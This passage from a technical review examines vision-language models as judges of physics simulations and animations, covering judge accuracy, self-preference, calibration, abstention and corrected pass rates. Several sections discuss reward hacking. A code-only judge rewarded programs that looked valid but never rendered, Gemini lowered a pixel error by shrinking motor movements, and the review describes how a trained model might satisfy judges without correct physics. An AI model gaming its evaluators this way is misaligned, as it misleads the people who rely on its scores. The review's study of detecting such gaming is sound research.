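Without the right images, every judge fell to about chance, so the verdicts depended on the images. Mirroring the images barely changed the accuracy of the three judges tested, which makes it unlikely that they had simply memorized the published figures. But when asked only which output was better overall, without naming a criterion, the judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy, including what they would have got right by guessing. Counting only accuracy above chance, they kept 54% to 93%, so the criterion mattered somewhat more than the first range suggests.

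The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Gemini chose the same output in every order on only 64.7% of questions, and Gemma-4-E4B on 20.4%, where random choices would give 13.8%.

The results don't prove that the judges ignored the criterion. The correct answer was always the paper's own method or a variant of it, and a better method may be better in several ways at once. In that case, even a judge that followed the criterion perfectly would keep most of its accuracy when the criterion was removed. Two human raters who did not know the authors' claims agreed with the authors on only 62.5% and 68.2% of the 88 questions that both felt able to answer. Gemini reached 80.9% on the 47 questions where both raters agreed with the authors.

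For a simulation, a score labelled "conservation" may instead measure how tidy the plot looks. A system that asks about conservation, direction and diffusion in separate queries, as *PhyGround* does with its criteria, could receive three high scores that all reflect the same overall impression. Together they would provide little more evidence than one score, even though they look like independent checks.

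Vu and colleagues propose a test in which two criteria favour different outputs. Simulation developers could easily build one from two plots of a pulse. In plot A, the pulse travels in the requested direction but loses 30% of its mass. In plot B, it keeps its mass but travels the wrong way. The judge should choose A for direction and B for conservation. A judge that always prefers the same plot gets one of the two questions right and scores 50%, however sensible that preference is. The plots need a fixed scale or a printed total, or the loss of mass may not be visible.

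A reference image also helped most judges in *VisionQ*. On the questions that had one, adding it raised the accuracy of the five larger judges by 4.9 to 9.8 points, though the gain for MiMo v2.5 was uncertain. Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy fell by 8.8 points. For a new simulation, a plot of the starting state could serve a similar purpose, because it at least shows the judge what should have been conserved.

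### What current models get right

Many of these failures come from models that are no longer the best available. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, including 28 about simple charts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge in WorldSolver, answered 87.2% correctly.

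Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model succeeds on a group only if it answers every variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure. On the visual groups alone, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 62.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 21.1%. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of a set of models got wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was in that set, which puts it at a disadvantage. Still, it was the best judge in *VisionQ* and the most cautious model in the blurring test, so a current model may do considerably better than the results of those two tests suggest.

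The remaining errors are mostly visual. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the wrong answers from the 18 models and attributed 73% of them to perception; a second model put the share at 72%. The largest group, 31% of all wrong answers, involved the position, direction or path of something in the image. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

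Asking the same question again may not help either. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of the questions correctly in all four tries and 97.9% in at least one. Nearly all its errors were therefore on questions it got wrong every time, which a majority vote would not correct. But a model that failed one variant usually succeeded on the other three, so a developer may gain more by redrawing the plot with different colours or layout than by repeating the query. Using a second model is less promising, because different models often failed on the same variant.

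Other evidence shows that VLMs can read plots well when the task is clear. Tang and colleagues' judge nearly always gave the same answers as humans to simple questions about charts. Gandhi and colleagues found that a data-analysis system solved more problems when its judge received the plots. In tests by Oamen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 81.0% of questions that required counting, calculating, comparing or finding patterns in scientific figures.

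A correct answer can still rest on a misreading, as when Gandhi and colleagues' judge rejected a faulty spectrum but apparently mistook a later peak for the first. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 15 models and 251 questions about multi-panel scientific figures. Depending on the model, 8% to 57% of correct answers contained an explicit factual error.

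Models seem to err more often because they misread or misinterpret the figure than because they lack scientific knowledge. In *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of life-science figures, 83% to 93% of each model's errors came from reading or interpreting the figure, such as choosing the wrong value or overlooking relevant evidence. Misapplied scientific principles accounted for 2.3% to 6.4%.

Giving a judge a more detailed image may not be enough for it to read a plot correctly. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B extra close-up tiles of the image, which hardly helped. When they instead told it which object and experimental condition the question concerned, without giving the measurement, its success rate rose by 22.8 percentage points, equivalent to 13 of the 57 questions. Some other models did best with both kinds of help. For a plot with several curves, a criterion such as "the dashed red line,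 total energy with friction switched off, stays within 1% of its starting value" should therefore work better than "energy is conserved".

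## Revising or training on the judge's verdicts

When a benchmark uses a judge only to measure outputs, its developers can correct the results for the judge's known error rates. This correction does not work for a system that keeps only the outputs that pass, because the wrong outputs that the judge accepts accumulate in the set it keeps.

Suppose half of 100 candidate simulations are wrong. The judge accepts every correct one but catches only 13% of the wrong ones, the rate Chen and colleagues measured for geometric errors in *VideoRSI*. About 93 candidates pass, and only 54% of those are correct, compared with 50% if every candidate were accepted.

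The effect of any judge on a pool of candidates is easiest to see in odds (right outputs divided by wrong ones):

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-r}{m},$$

where $r$ is the share of right outputs that the judge rejects and $m$ is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. This judge multiplies the odds by only 1.15. The data checks in the same experiment, which caught 93% of the geometric errors, would multiply them by 15 and leave a pool that is 94% right.

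Revising the rejected simulations doesn't solve the problem. If the system rewrites each one until the judge accepts it, and every new version has the same 50% chance of being right, 54% of the final 100 simulations will be right.

Training goes further because it changes what the model produces. Suppose most of a model's wrong simulations have faults that the judge always catches, but a few have faults that it never catches. Developers keep the simulations that pass and train the model until it produces only similar ones.

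| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong, with a fault the judge catches | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong, with a fault the judge misses | 10 | 50 |
| Judge's pass rate | 20% | 100% |
| Judge's agreement with an expert | 90% | 50% |
| False acceptance rate | 11% | 100% |

The training was useful, since five times as many simulations are now right. But the judge, though unchanged, is now worthless for this model, because its 90% agreement held only for the old mix of faults. Real training has a less extreme effect, but in the same direction.

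*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a robotics study, shows that a low overall error rate can hide a judge's errors on one batch. It compared several judges on recorded attempts by robots whose control programs improve over successive generations. Overall, a learned success classifier accepted every successful attempt and only 11% of the failures. But in one generation, after an update of the classifier that apparently included no failures, it accepted all 36 failed attempts, while every other judge rejected them all.

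In another experiment, a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, decided whether to keep each new generation, while a sealed judge outside the loop checked its decisions. The VLM kept 3 of 15 candidates, none of which the sealed judge rejected, but it rolled back two that the sealed judge certified as improvements. It missed improvements mostly because its statistical test ran out of attempts before reaching a decision. A cautious rule for keeping changes can therefore protect a system from an unreliable judge, but also slow its progress.

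### Training on animations that pass

*SimuScene* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also titled *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, reports the most complete experiment with simulation code. Its dataset has 7,659 short descriptions of physical scenes from mechanics, electromagnetism, optics, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. A language model has to write a Python program that animates each scene.

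GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and statements about what the video should show. For a charged particle inside a dome, for example, one statement is that the particle visibly slows as it spirals upwards. DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the statements and revised faulty ones, and people verified the 334 scenes in the test set. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, watches the video and marks each of the 4 to 12 statements as true or false. An animation passes only if every statement is true.

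Among ten language models, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest pass rate (21.5%), followed by GPT-5 (20.5%). DeepSeek-R1 did better on mechanics (27.7%) than on optics (8.4%). These models date from 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Two doctoral students in computer vision checked the judge by watching DeepSeek-R1's animations, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. The comparison below uses the published counts.

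| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 613 | 108 | 721 |
| Judge fails | 152 | 1,263 | 1,415 |
| Total | 765 | 1,371 | 2,136 |

The judge agreed with people on 87.8% of the animations (Cohen's kappa 0.73). A judge that failed every animation would have agreed on 64%. It accepted 8% of the wrong animations and rejected 20% of the right ones. This is a good result for a measuring instrument, especially since the two students agreed with each other on only 87% before their discussion.

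The error rate that matters for selecting training examples is the share of passes that were wrong, which was 15% (108 of 721). Wang and colleagues first trained their models to imitate DeepSeek-R1 programs that had passed, using part of a collection of 12,556. If the same error rate applies, nearly 1,900 programs in the full collection were wrong.

They then used reinforcement learning. The model writes eight programs for each scene, and each program earns a reward of 1 if its animation passes on every statement and 0 otherwise. Training makes the programs that score above the average of the eight more likely. Three VLMs vote on the reward, and a fourth, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scores only the final results, so programs that exploit errors in the three voting models might not score well in the final evaluation. One of the three, Qwen3-VL, comes from the same family as the fourth, which weakens this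 protection somewhat.

| Model and stage | Playable videos | Passes, judge | Passes, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 7B, after imitation | 30.0% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| 32B, untrained | 51.0% | 11.1% | – |
| 32B, after imitation | 74.3% | 17.4% | – |
| 32B, after reinforcement learning | 90.6% | 36.9% | – |

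All percentages are shares of all attempts, including programs that produced no video. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, ended up performing much better than DeepSeek-R1.

### What people confirmed

Human raters confirmed the smaller model's gains. They passed more of its animations than the judge did, so the judge had not inflated its score.

However, the model mostly improved at writing code that produces a playable video, and a given video was no more likely to be right. After imitation training, 30.0% of attempts produced a playable video and people passed 6.1% of all attempts, or about 20% of the playable videos. After reinforcement learning, 81.5% of attempts produced a playable video and people passed 15.8% of all attempts, or about 19% of the playable videos. The extra videos may have come from harder scenes, in which case these shares understate the model's progress.

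The larger model does seem to have learned more about the scenes themselves. Wang and colleagues compared its untrained, imitation-trained and final versions only on attempts where all three produced a playable video. The judge passed 23% of these videos for the untrained model, 24% after imitation and 44% after reinforcement learning. This is the study's strongest sign that a visual reward can improve the motion, but it rests only on the VLM's verdicts, because the human pass rates cover only the smaller model.

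They cite agreement with people after training, which was 88.7% in one analysis and 86.9% in another, as evidence that the model had not learned to exploit its judges. A judge that failed every animation would have agreed with people 81% to 84% of the time, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The pass rates and the 88.7% together imply that the fourth judge accepted only 3% to 4% of the trained model's wrong outputs, compared with 8% of DeepSeek-R1's. This is stronger evidence that the model had not learned to exploit that judge. It would be more useful to know how often the three reward judges accepted wrong outputs by the end of training, since those are the judges the model was trained to satisfy.

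Wang and colleagues also gave the same judge model only the code, without the video, and asked it to predict whether each statement would be true. Its agreement with people fell to 69.1%. Most of the additional errors were wrong rejections. The code-only judge wrongly rejected 499 animations, against 152 for the video judge, and wrongly accepted 162, against 108. These counts mostly contradict Wang and colleagues' explanation that judging from code is weaker because it produces optimistic verdicts.

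A model trained on code-only verdicts earned at least as much reward as the models trained on video but wrote worse simulations. The paper points out that code which looks valid but never renders can exploit such a judge. This is the closest the study comes to reward exploitation, and the judge read only text.

### Putting a measurement in the loop

A system can measure whether a revision helped instead of relying on the judge's verdict. *VID2SID* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this when adjusting a robot simulator's friction, damping and other settings to match the real robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares a video of the real robot with one of the simulation, describes the difference and proposes new settings. A tracking program then measures the average distance, in pixels, between the real and simulated positions. After ten rounds, the system returns the settings with the smallest measured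 error.

In one round with a robot finger, Gemini judged the simulated finger too slow and too heavily damped. It cut the friction setting from 143 to 25 and the damping from 190 to 30, and the error fell by 59%, from 50.1 to 20.7 pixels. In another run, Gemini judged that the simulated finger overshot, so it raised the damping from 25 to 65. The error nearly doubled, from 11.4 to 22.5 pixels, although Gemini had reported higher confidence in this change (0.85) than in the successful one (0.7).

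Only 52% of the 106 recommendations reduced the error. A loop that always kept the latest version would have kept many of the harmful changes. Qiu and colleagues conclude that Gemini is good at naming a visible mismatch but poor at estimating how large the correction should be, particularly when the simulation is already close. A correct verdict such as "too slow" can therefore still lead to a worse program.

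Gemini could also lower the pixel error without improving the simulation. It could change how far the motors moved both the real and the simulated robot, and smaller movements bring the two closer together in pixels. In the successful example, it reduced the swing of one joint from 38 to 25 degrees and the other from 35 to 30, so the better settings probably account for only part of the 59%. In the failure, the error rose even though the swings became smaller.

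Qiu and colleagues guarded against this with minimum swings and a final test on four fixed movements that the system had not trained on. On that test, the system's average error for the finger was 10.9 pixels, compared with 12.1 for the best conventional optimizer. The system's three runs ranged from 4.9 to 19.5 and the optimizer's from 11.9 to 12.3, so the advantage is far from certain. Removing the video and leaving only the numbers raised the error by 66% for the finger but lowered it by 38% for a soft tentacle, which was harder to track.

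The data-analysis system described by Gandhi and colleagues also combines pictures with numbers when it compares explanations for a dataset. In one case, it had to explain a spectral line, a peak in the light from a gas. The judge detected a dip in the centre that a single bell-shaped curve could not produce, and residuals of up to 15 times the expected noise. Another agent proposed five models, including the original curve, and the system fitted them all. Two of them reproduced every feature of the plot, so the judge could not choose between them from the picture alone. It chose the simpler one, which was the model that had generated the data, based on a 17-point advantage in the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters.

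Without such a penalty, a loop that rewards good-looking fits would tend towards ever more complicated curves.

When the same system corrects a faulty plot, the judge's rubric includes checks on scientific accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the plot must pass them all. The agents that rewrite the code receive the list of problems and suggested fixes but not the rubric, which makes it harder for them to satisfy a criterion's wording without fixing the plot. The loop ends when the plot passes or after a preset number of attempts.

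On two of the ten test problems, all nine versions of the system failed, with or without images. One problem involved people changing their behaviour during an epidemic, and in the other, a spectrum of the polarization of the cosmic microwave background replaced its temperature spectrum. The benchmark records only whether the whole workflow succeeded, so these failures could come from the judge, the proposed models or the code.

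### One model in three roles

Liang and Liao (2026), in *ManimCode*, trained a small model, with four billion parameters, to criticise and repair the educational animations it writes in Manim, a Python library for mathematical graphics. As Writer, the model produces a program from a request. As Reviewer, it looks at eight frames and the code, gives four scores from 1 to 5 and lists defects. As Reviser, it rewrites the program. The loop allows up to ten renders and keeps the version with the best average score, provided its scores for matching and covering the request have not dropped much.

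The training data came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, that had played the same three roles. Liang and Liao kept 24,034 animations whose best version scored at least 3.75 when that model reviewed its own work. They also kept the crashes, criticisms and revisions, so the small model could learn to correct mistakes as well as write finished programs. A reinforcement learning stage then trained the Reviser on the small model's own failures, with Qwen3.8-27B again scoring quality.

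The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was not part of the loop and was not given the code. It scored the results from 1 to 5. Quality is the average score of the animations that rendered, out of 500 test requests.

| Version of the 4B model | Programs that rendered | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 7.0% | 2.34 |
| Untrained, with the loop | 52.6% | 2.48 |
| Trained on examples, one attempt | 64.4% | 2.82 |
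| Trained on examples, with the loop | 88.6% | 2.89 |
| After reinforcement learning, with the loop | 96.6% | 2.94 |

The loop mainly repairs programs that crash. For these, the renderer supplies an error message, so nobody has to judge a picture. The loop's effect on quality is small, though the average may understate it because it now includes repaired programs that previously produced nothing.

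The reward helps to explain why reinforcement learning also acted mostly on crashes. For a program that had crashed, a revision that still failed earned 0, and one that rendered earned

$$r = 1 + \frac{q-3}{8},$$

where $q$ is the average of two quality scores from 1 to 5. Even the worst animation that rendered earned 0.75 and the best earned 1.25, so most of the reward came from rendering at all. For programs that already worked, Qwen3.8-27B compared the new version with the old in both orders. The revision earned a point only if it won both times. Near-copies of the old program earned nothing.

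Liang and Liao also checked Gemini's scores against a person's preferences. One team member compared 98 pairs of animations without knowing which model had made each one. Each pair had one animation by their model and one by GPT-4o or Qwen3.8-27B. When both the person and Gemini had a preference, they agreed 67% of the time. Agreement was 79% when Gemini's scores differed by at least half a point and 29% when they differed by less than a quarter of a point, though the 29% comes from only 14 pairs. The person did not compare animations from before and after training, so only Gemini's scores support the improvement in quality.

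The examples include two revisions that the loop could not get right. In one animation, a list overlapped a progress bar. The Reviser moved the list down, which cleared the bar but pushed the end of the list off the screen. Moving the list back up brought back the overlap. The Reviewer scored the version with the list cut off higher, so the loop kept it. Keeping the best-scored version protects against revisions that make the animation worse, but that version can still be faulty.

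In an example that matters more for science, the Reviser corrected a wrong sum in an explanation, but Gemini gave the animation 3.00 both before and after. Training on scores like these would not reward the correction.

Changing only the judge can greatly change a loop's results. *ImageRSI* (2026) describes a system that revises generated images using a judge's feedback. On the MindBench benchmark, the system scored 24.2% with Qwen3.6-Plus as the judge and 44.2% with GPT-6 Astra. With Qwen3.8-27B it scored 38.6%, which rose to 48.2% after that judge had trained on the system's past judgements. These results give developers some reason to improve the judge before the writer.

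### When writer and judge are related

A judge might favour outputs by its own model or by related ones. The difficulty in measuring this self-preference is that a good model may deserve its high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing the judge's score for its own model's answers with a trusted "gold" score for the same answers:

$$\text{self-preference} = \bar{s}_{\text{judge}} - \bar{s}_{\text{gold}}.$$

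Suppose a judge passes 80% of the simulations by its own model and 60% of those by another. If data checks and experts find that 75% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, then accuracy explains 15 points of the 20-point gap and self-preference explains the other five. Including the second model also shows that the judge is not lenient with every model. *Beyond the Surface* studied only written answers, not simulations.

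The closest evidence involving images comes from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), in which VLMs scored image captions. Every model tested gave its own captions higher scores than expected, with or without a reference caption. The bias was fairly strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak for GPT-4o. Gemini gave one of its own captions the highest possible score, 1.000, while most other judges scored the same caption below their own averages. Qwen models also tended to favour one another, doing so in nine of 12 pairings.

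But a caption is text, and a judge may respond to familiar phrasing. A rendered plot shows much less of the writer's style, apart from titles, labels and perhaps a habitual layout, so the bias could be weaker for plots and animations. Neither study measured it there. WorldSolver has most of the data needed to test this, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own simulations and those of six other models, and every simulation also has a score from data checks.

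A wrong assumption shared by the writer and the judge may be a bigger danger than favouritism. Shende and Camburn's system had little protection against this because it used one model for nearly everything. Hiding the writer's identity would not help, since the judge would make the same mistake when assessing anyone's simulation.

One of the scenes that Wang and colleagues show as representative contains an error of this kind. A ball leaves a ramp horizontally at a height of 1.2 metres and a speed of at most 3 metres per second, and "travels for 1.6 seconds before landing". Under normal gravity, it would land after

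$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.2}{9.8}} \approx 0.49 \text{ seconds}.$$

At full speed, the ball would also travel 4.8 metres in 1.6 seconds, but the box around it is only two metres long. GPT-4o wrote the scene and was responsible for checking that it was plausible. If a statement requires the flight to last 1.6 seconds, a correct animation fails and a wrong one earns the reward. Having three judges vote on the video, or having people mark the same statement, cannot fix this. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 scenes from the reinforcement learning data and found that only 80% met their standards, with unclear physical descriptions among the main problems.

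A judge may also rely too much on information from the system it is judging. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of systems that generate and revise videos, cites work that found a bias towards execution logs in Qwen-VL judges. For a simulation, a log line such as "collision resolved" could influence the verdict in the same way as a misleading title. The survey also describes VideoGen-Agent, a system that uses the same judge and rubric for training and for automatic testing. If training exploited a weakness in that judge, scores on the automatic test would still rise, so the comparisons with human ratings are the main evidence of improvement.

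None of these experiments found a model learning to fool a VLM that watches its animations, but they were weak tests because training was short. The reinforcement learning in *SimuScene* ran for 150 steps, and *ManimCode* used a version from step 20. Longer training gives a model more chances to find a fault that the judges miss. Developers can watch for this by running data checks on a sample of outputs throughout training, without using the results as a reward. If the judges' pass rate keeps rising while the share of outputs that pass the data checks stays flat or falls, the model is probably learning to satisfy the judges without getting the physics right.

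## Confidence scores and corrected pass rates

Shende and Camburn's judge gives a confidence score with each verdict. If those scores were reliable, a system could act on high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to a data check or an expert. In Vid2Sid, though, Gemini's confidence was higher for a harmful change than for a helpful one.

A stable judge gives the same answer on repeated runs, an accurate one gives the right answer, and a calibrated one is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A judge can do well on all three and still be useless. If 80% of the simulations are right, a judge that passes everything with 80% confidence is stable, calibrated and 80% accurate, but it catches none of the wrong ones.

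Stability is the easiest of the three to measure because it needs no expert. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times, at the setting meant to remove randomness. All ten runs agreed on 80% of the pairs, and any two runs disagreed on an average of 6.4%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that another text judge changed its verdict only when its average probability for "criterion met" was between 0.4 and 0.6. Repeated runs, such as the five in WorldSolver, can therefore reveal borderline verdicts but not errors that the judge makes every time. Stability is also a poor sign of ability. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o.

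### Hit rates and confidence

To measure calibration, researchers sort verdicts into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The counts here are invented.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 (55%) | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 60 | 80% | 42 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 120 | 95% | 90 (75%) | 20 points |

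The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{20 \times 0.05 + 60 \times 0.10 + 120 \times 0.20}{200} = 0.155.$$

*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can look well calibrated by always reporting its average accuracy, even though this doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. The judge in the table could get an ECE of zero by reporting 71.5% every time. AUC reveals this problem because it measures how often a right verdict gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A judge that always reported the same confidence would have an AUC of 0.5, and the judge in the table has an AUC of only 0.56. A system needs a high AUC to decide which verdicts an expert should check. It also needs a low ECE to estimate how many of the unchecked verdicts are wrong.

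### Confidence about speeds and distances

*NICE FACT* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models' confidence when estimating physical quantities, such as a car's speed, from the *QuantiPhy* videos. It tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

They first ran three tests to find the causes of wrong answers. In one, the models had to identify which kinds of visual information a question required, such as depth, a reference length or tracking over several frames. Only Gemma 3 scored above 50% F1, at 55%. In another, the models had to choose which of five formulas applied, and all scored below 40%. In the third, they had to say when an event happened or what happened at a given time, and all six did far worse than people. Adding each frame's time to the input improved results on the timing test but not on the other two.

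The visual test does not directly measure visual perception, since a model could track a car well without selecting "multi-frame reasoning" as the right label. But all six models estimated the quantities more accurately when Lan and colleagues supplied the correct visual requirements and formulas. Accuracy fell when the models had to build on their own selections. A criterion for a simulation should therefore state the formula instead of leaving the judge to choose one.

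The confidence score was the probability that the model assigned to the text of its answer. This score was low whether or not the answer was accurate, so it did little to distinguish good estimates from bad ones. The measure itself may be partly responsible, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on values near 9.8 may split it among "9.8", "9.80" and "9.81".

Lan and colleagues consider ECE inapplicable to open numerical answers and propose a neighbourhood confusion index (NCI) instead. NCI is the average probability of ten values near the true answer divided by the probability of the true answer, with an ideal of 1. The neighbourhood extends 2.5 units either side of the true answer, whatever the quantity. If the true speed is 1 m/s, a model would need to give 3.5 m/s about as much probability as the correct value to come close to the ideal. Their second measure, the neighbourhood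 calibration error (NCE), gives more weight to probability closer to the true value, so a higher NCE is better, despite the word "error".

Their calibration method adjusts the probability $P(u)$ of each candidate answer $u$ according to the average probability $\bar{P}_{\text{near}}(u)$ of its neighbours:

$$\tilde{P}(u) \propto P(u)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\bar{P}_{\text{near}}(u)}{P(u)}\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

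Lan and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as the weight on the model's own prediction and set it to 0.5. At that value, $P(u)$ cancels and leaves $\sqrt{\bar{P}_{\text{near}}(u)}$. If the neighbours do not include the answer itself, the model's confidence in its answer does not affect the result.

| Model | NCI before | NCI after (ideal 1) | NCE before | NCE after (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
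| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.114 | 0.951 | 0.0340 | 0.0357 |
| Gemma3-12B | 5.470 | 0.217 | 0.0342 | 0.0360 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.970 | 1.025 | 0.0394 | 0.0394 |
| GLM-4.6V | 1.963 | 0.948 | 0.0401 | 0.0406 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 1.313 | 1.089 | 0.0322 | 0.0317 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.0351 | 0.0359 |

The method brought four models close to the ideal NCI, overshot badly for Gemma and left Molmo slightly worse. NCE hardly changed. Temperature scaling, an older method that divides the model's raw scores by a constant, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's NCE much further, to 0.215, but lowered NCE for four of the six models. Neither index measures whether confident answers are more often right, so we can infer little about PASS and FAIL verdicts from these gains. ECE and AUC work for those verdicts without modification.

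### Confidence in verdicts

*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a judge's task. Its VLM judges answer eight yes-or-no questions about each AI-generated video and state their confidence. *PhyMetric* reports that accuracy fell to about 50%, even at high confidence, when the general question "Is this video physically plausible?" replaced the specific ones. But the answer key has four yeses and four noes for each scene, so a judge that answers the general question the same way all eight times will always score 50%. The key also describes a correct video rather than the generated one, so a judge loses a point when it notices an error in the video. The results therefore don't show how well calibrated these judges are.

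*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities that VLM judges assigned to each score from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on one score in 83% of cases, but it matched the human score in only 32%. Only one person scored each answer, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the human scores.

Kumar and colleagues then used conformal prediction, which turns a score into a range. In its simplest form, the method predicts human scores from the judge's probabilities, measures the errors on human-scored examples, and makes each new range wide enough to have covered 90% of them. Gemini's ranges averaged 2.85 points on a scale spanning four points, so many of them would include both passing and failing scores. The other two judges' ranges were wider still, which shows that overconfident probabilities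 can contain useful information. On a captioning benchmark with several human raters per item, another judge's ranges were 4.5 times narrower, so noisy labels and hard tasks account for much of the width.

The calibration of stated confidence varies widely. On image-based questions in Vietnamese, *VMMU* (2025) measured an ECE of 0.48 for GPT-4.1 and 0.18 for o3. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) found an ECE of 0.018 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about everyday videos. Accepting only its confident answers cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, with 63.7% of the questions answered.

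Ortiz then reduced the number of frames from as many as 18 to six. The median confidence stayed at 0.9, so he concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence. But with six frames, the same confidence threshold accepted only 53.7% of answers, and the error rate among them was still about 9%. Confidence must therefore have dropped on many of the questions where the missing frames mattered. High confidence was reasonable for the third of the questions that were about things visible in a single frame. A fault that occurs between frames of an animation is a harder case, because the frames the judge sees contain no sign that anything is missing.

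*VL-Calibration* (2026) used training to reduce ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 in Qwen3-VL models. But Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that the models' confidence depended little on the reasoning they wrote, before or after this training. When they hid all of a model's reasoning from it, its confidence went up. When a model without this training wrote something like "wait, let me recheck", its confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. The models still had the image and the question, so they may have based their confidence on how hard the question looked. Even so, a judge may write that it cannot read an axis and report high confidence anyway.

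### Using an UNCERTAIN verdict

A calibrated confidence score lets a developer decide when an expert check is worth the cost. If a check costs $c$ and accepting a wrong simulation costs $L$, the check pays off when the chance that the simulation is wrong exceeds $c/L$. With a $5 check and a $200 loss, the threshold is 2.5%. In Ortiz's experiment, even the confident answers were wrong 9.4% of the time, so all of them would need checking at these prices.

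UNCERTAIN is a cruder signal, but the system can still respond to it by taking more frames, enlarging the plot, running a data check or asking an expert. It should not rewrite the simulation, because an unreadable picture is not evidence of a fault in the physics.

UNCERTAIN verdicts should also be reported separately. If a judge passes 60 of 100 animations, fails 25 and is uncertain about 15, the pass rate is between 60% and 75%, before correcting for the judge's errors. Leaving out the uncertain cases gives 71%, which is right only if they would pass as often as the others, and they are probably harder.

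Models seldom abstain unless encouraged to. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took exam questions with images and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image. With a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5 on 5%. A prompt that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer raised these rates to 42% and 37%. Claude's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only one point, and GPT-5's by 6.5 points. Adding a second Claude agent to verify each answer raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 83%, but cut accuracy on answerable ones from 61% to 38%. On spatial questions, *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found no model that both abstained in more than 55% of the cases where it should have and was right in more than 55% of the cases where it did abstain.

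The abstention option therefore needs its own test. *CaliBench* (2026), which checks whether generated videos of chance events such as dice rolls have realistic outcomes, lets a VLM mark a clip as unscorable. It reports how often the VLM rejects clips that a person could score and how often it scores clips that a person could not. The VLM and the person agreed on 152 of 162 clips. In one disagreement, the VLM read a leftward walk as a rightward one, an error that an UNCERTAIN option does not prevent.

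### Correcting a pass rate

Someone who wants to know how many simulations are right, but not which ones, can correct for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right outputs and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. If the true share of right outputs is $\theta$, the observed pass rate $p$ is

$$p = a\theta + b(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-b}{a-b}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. For an observed rate of 0.60, with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.30$,

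$$\theta = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} \approx 0.46.$$

The raw pass rate was above 50% even though most of the simulations were wrong. With these error rates, it would be too high whenever fewer than about 86% of the simulations were right.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula requires $a$ to be greater than $b$. In practice, the difference has to be large. In the *VideoRSI* test with planted errors, the rates for geometric faults were $a = 1.00$ and $b = 0.87$. With these values, an observed rate of 0.93 gives an estimate of 0.46, while 0.95 gives 0.62. A shift of 0.02, about the standard error with 200 animations, therefore changes the estimate by 0.15. $b$ is also uncertain because it comes from only 30 faulty programs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 0.96, a range compatible with almost any true rate.

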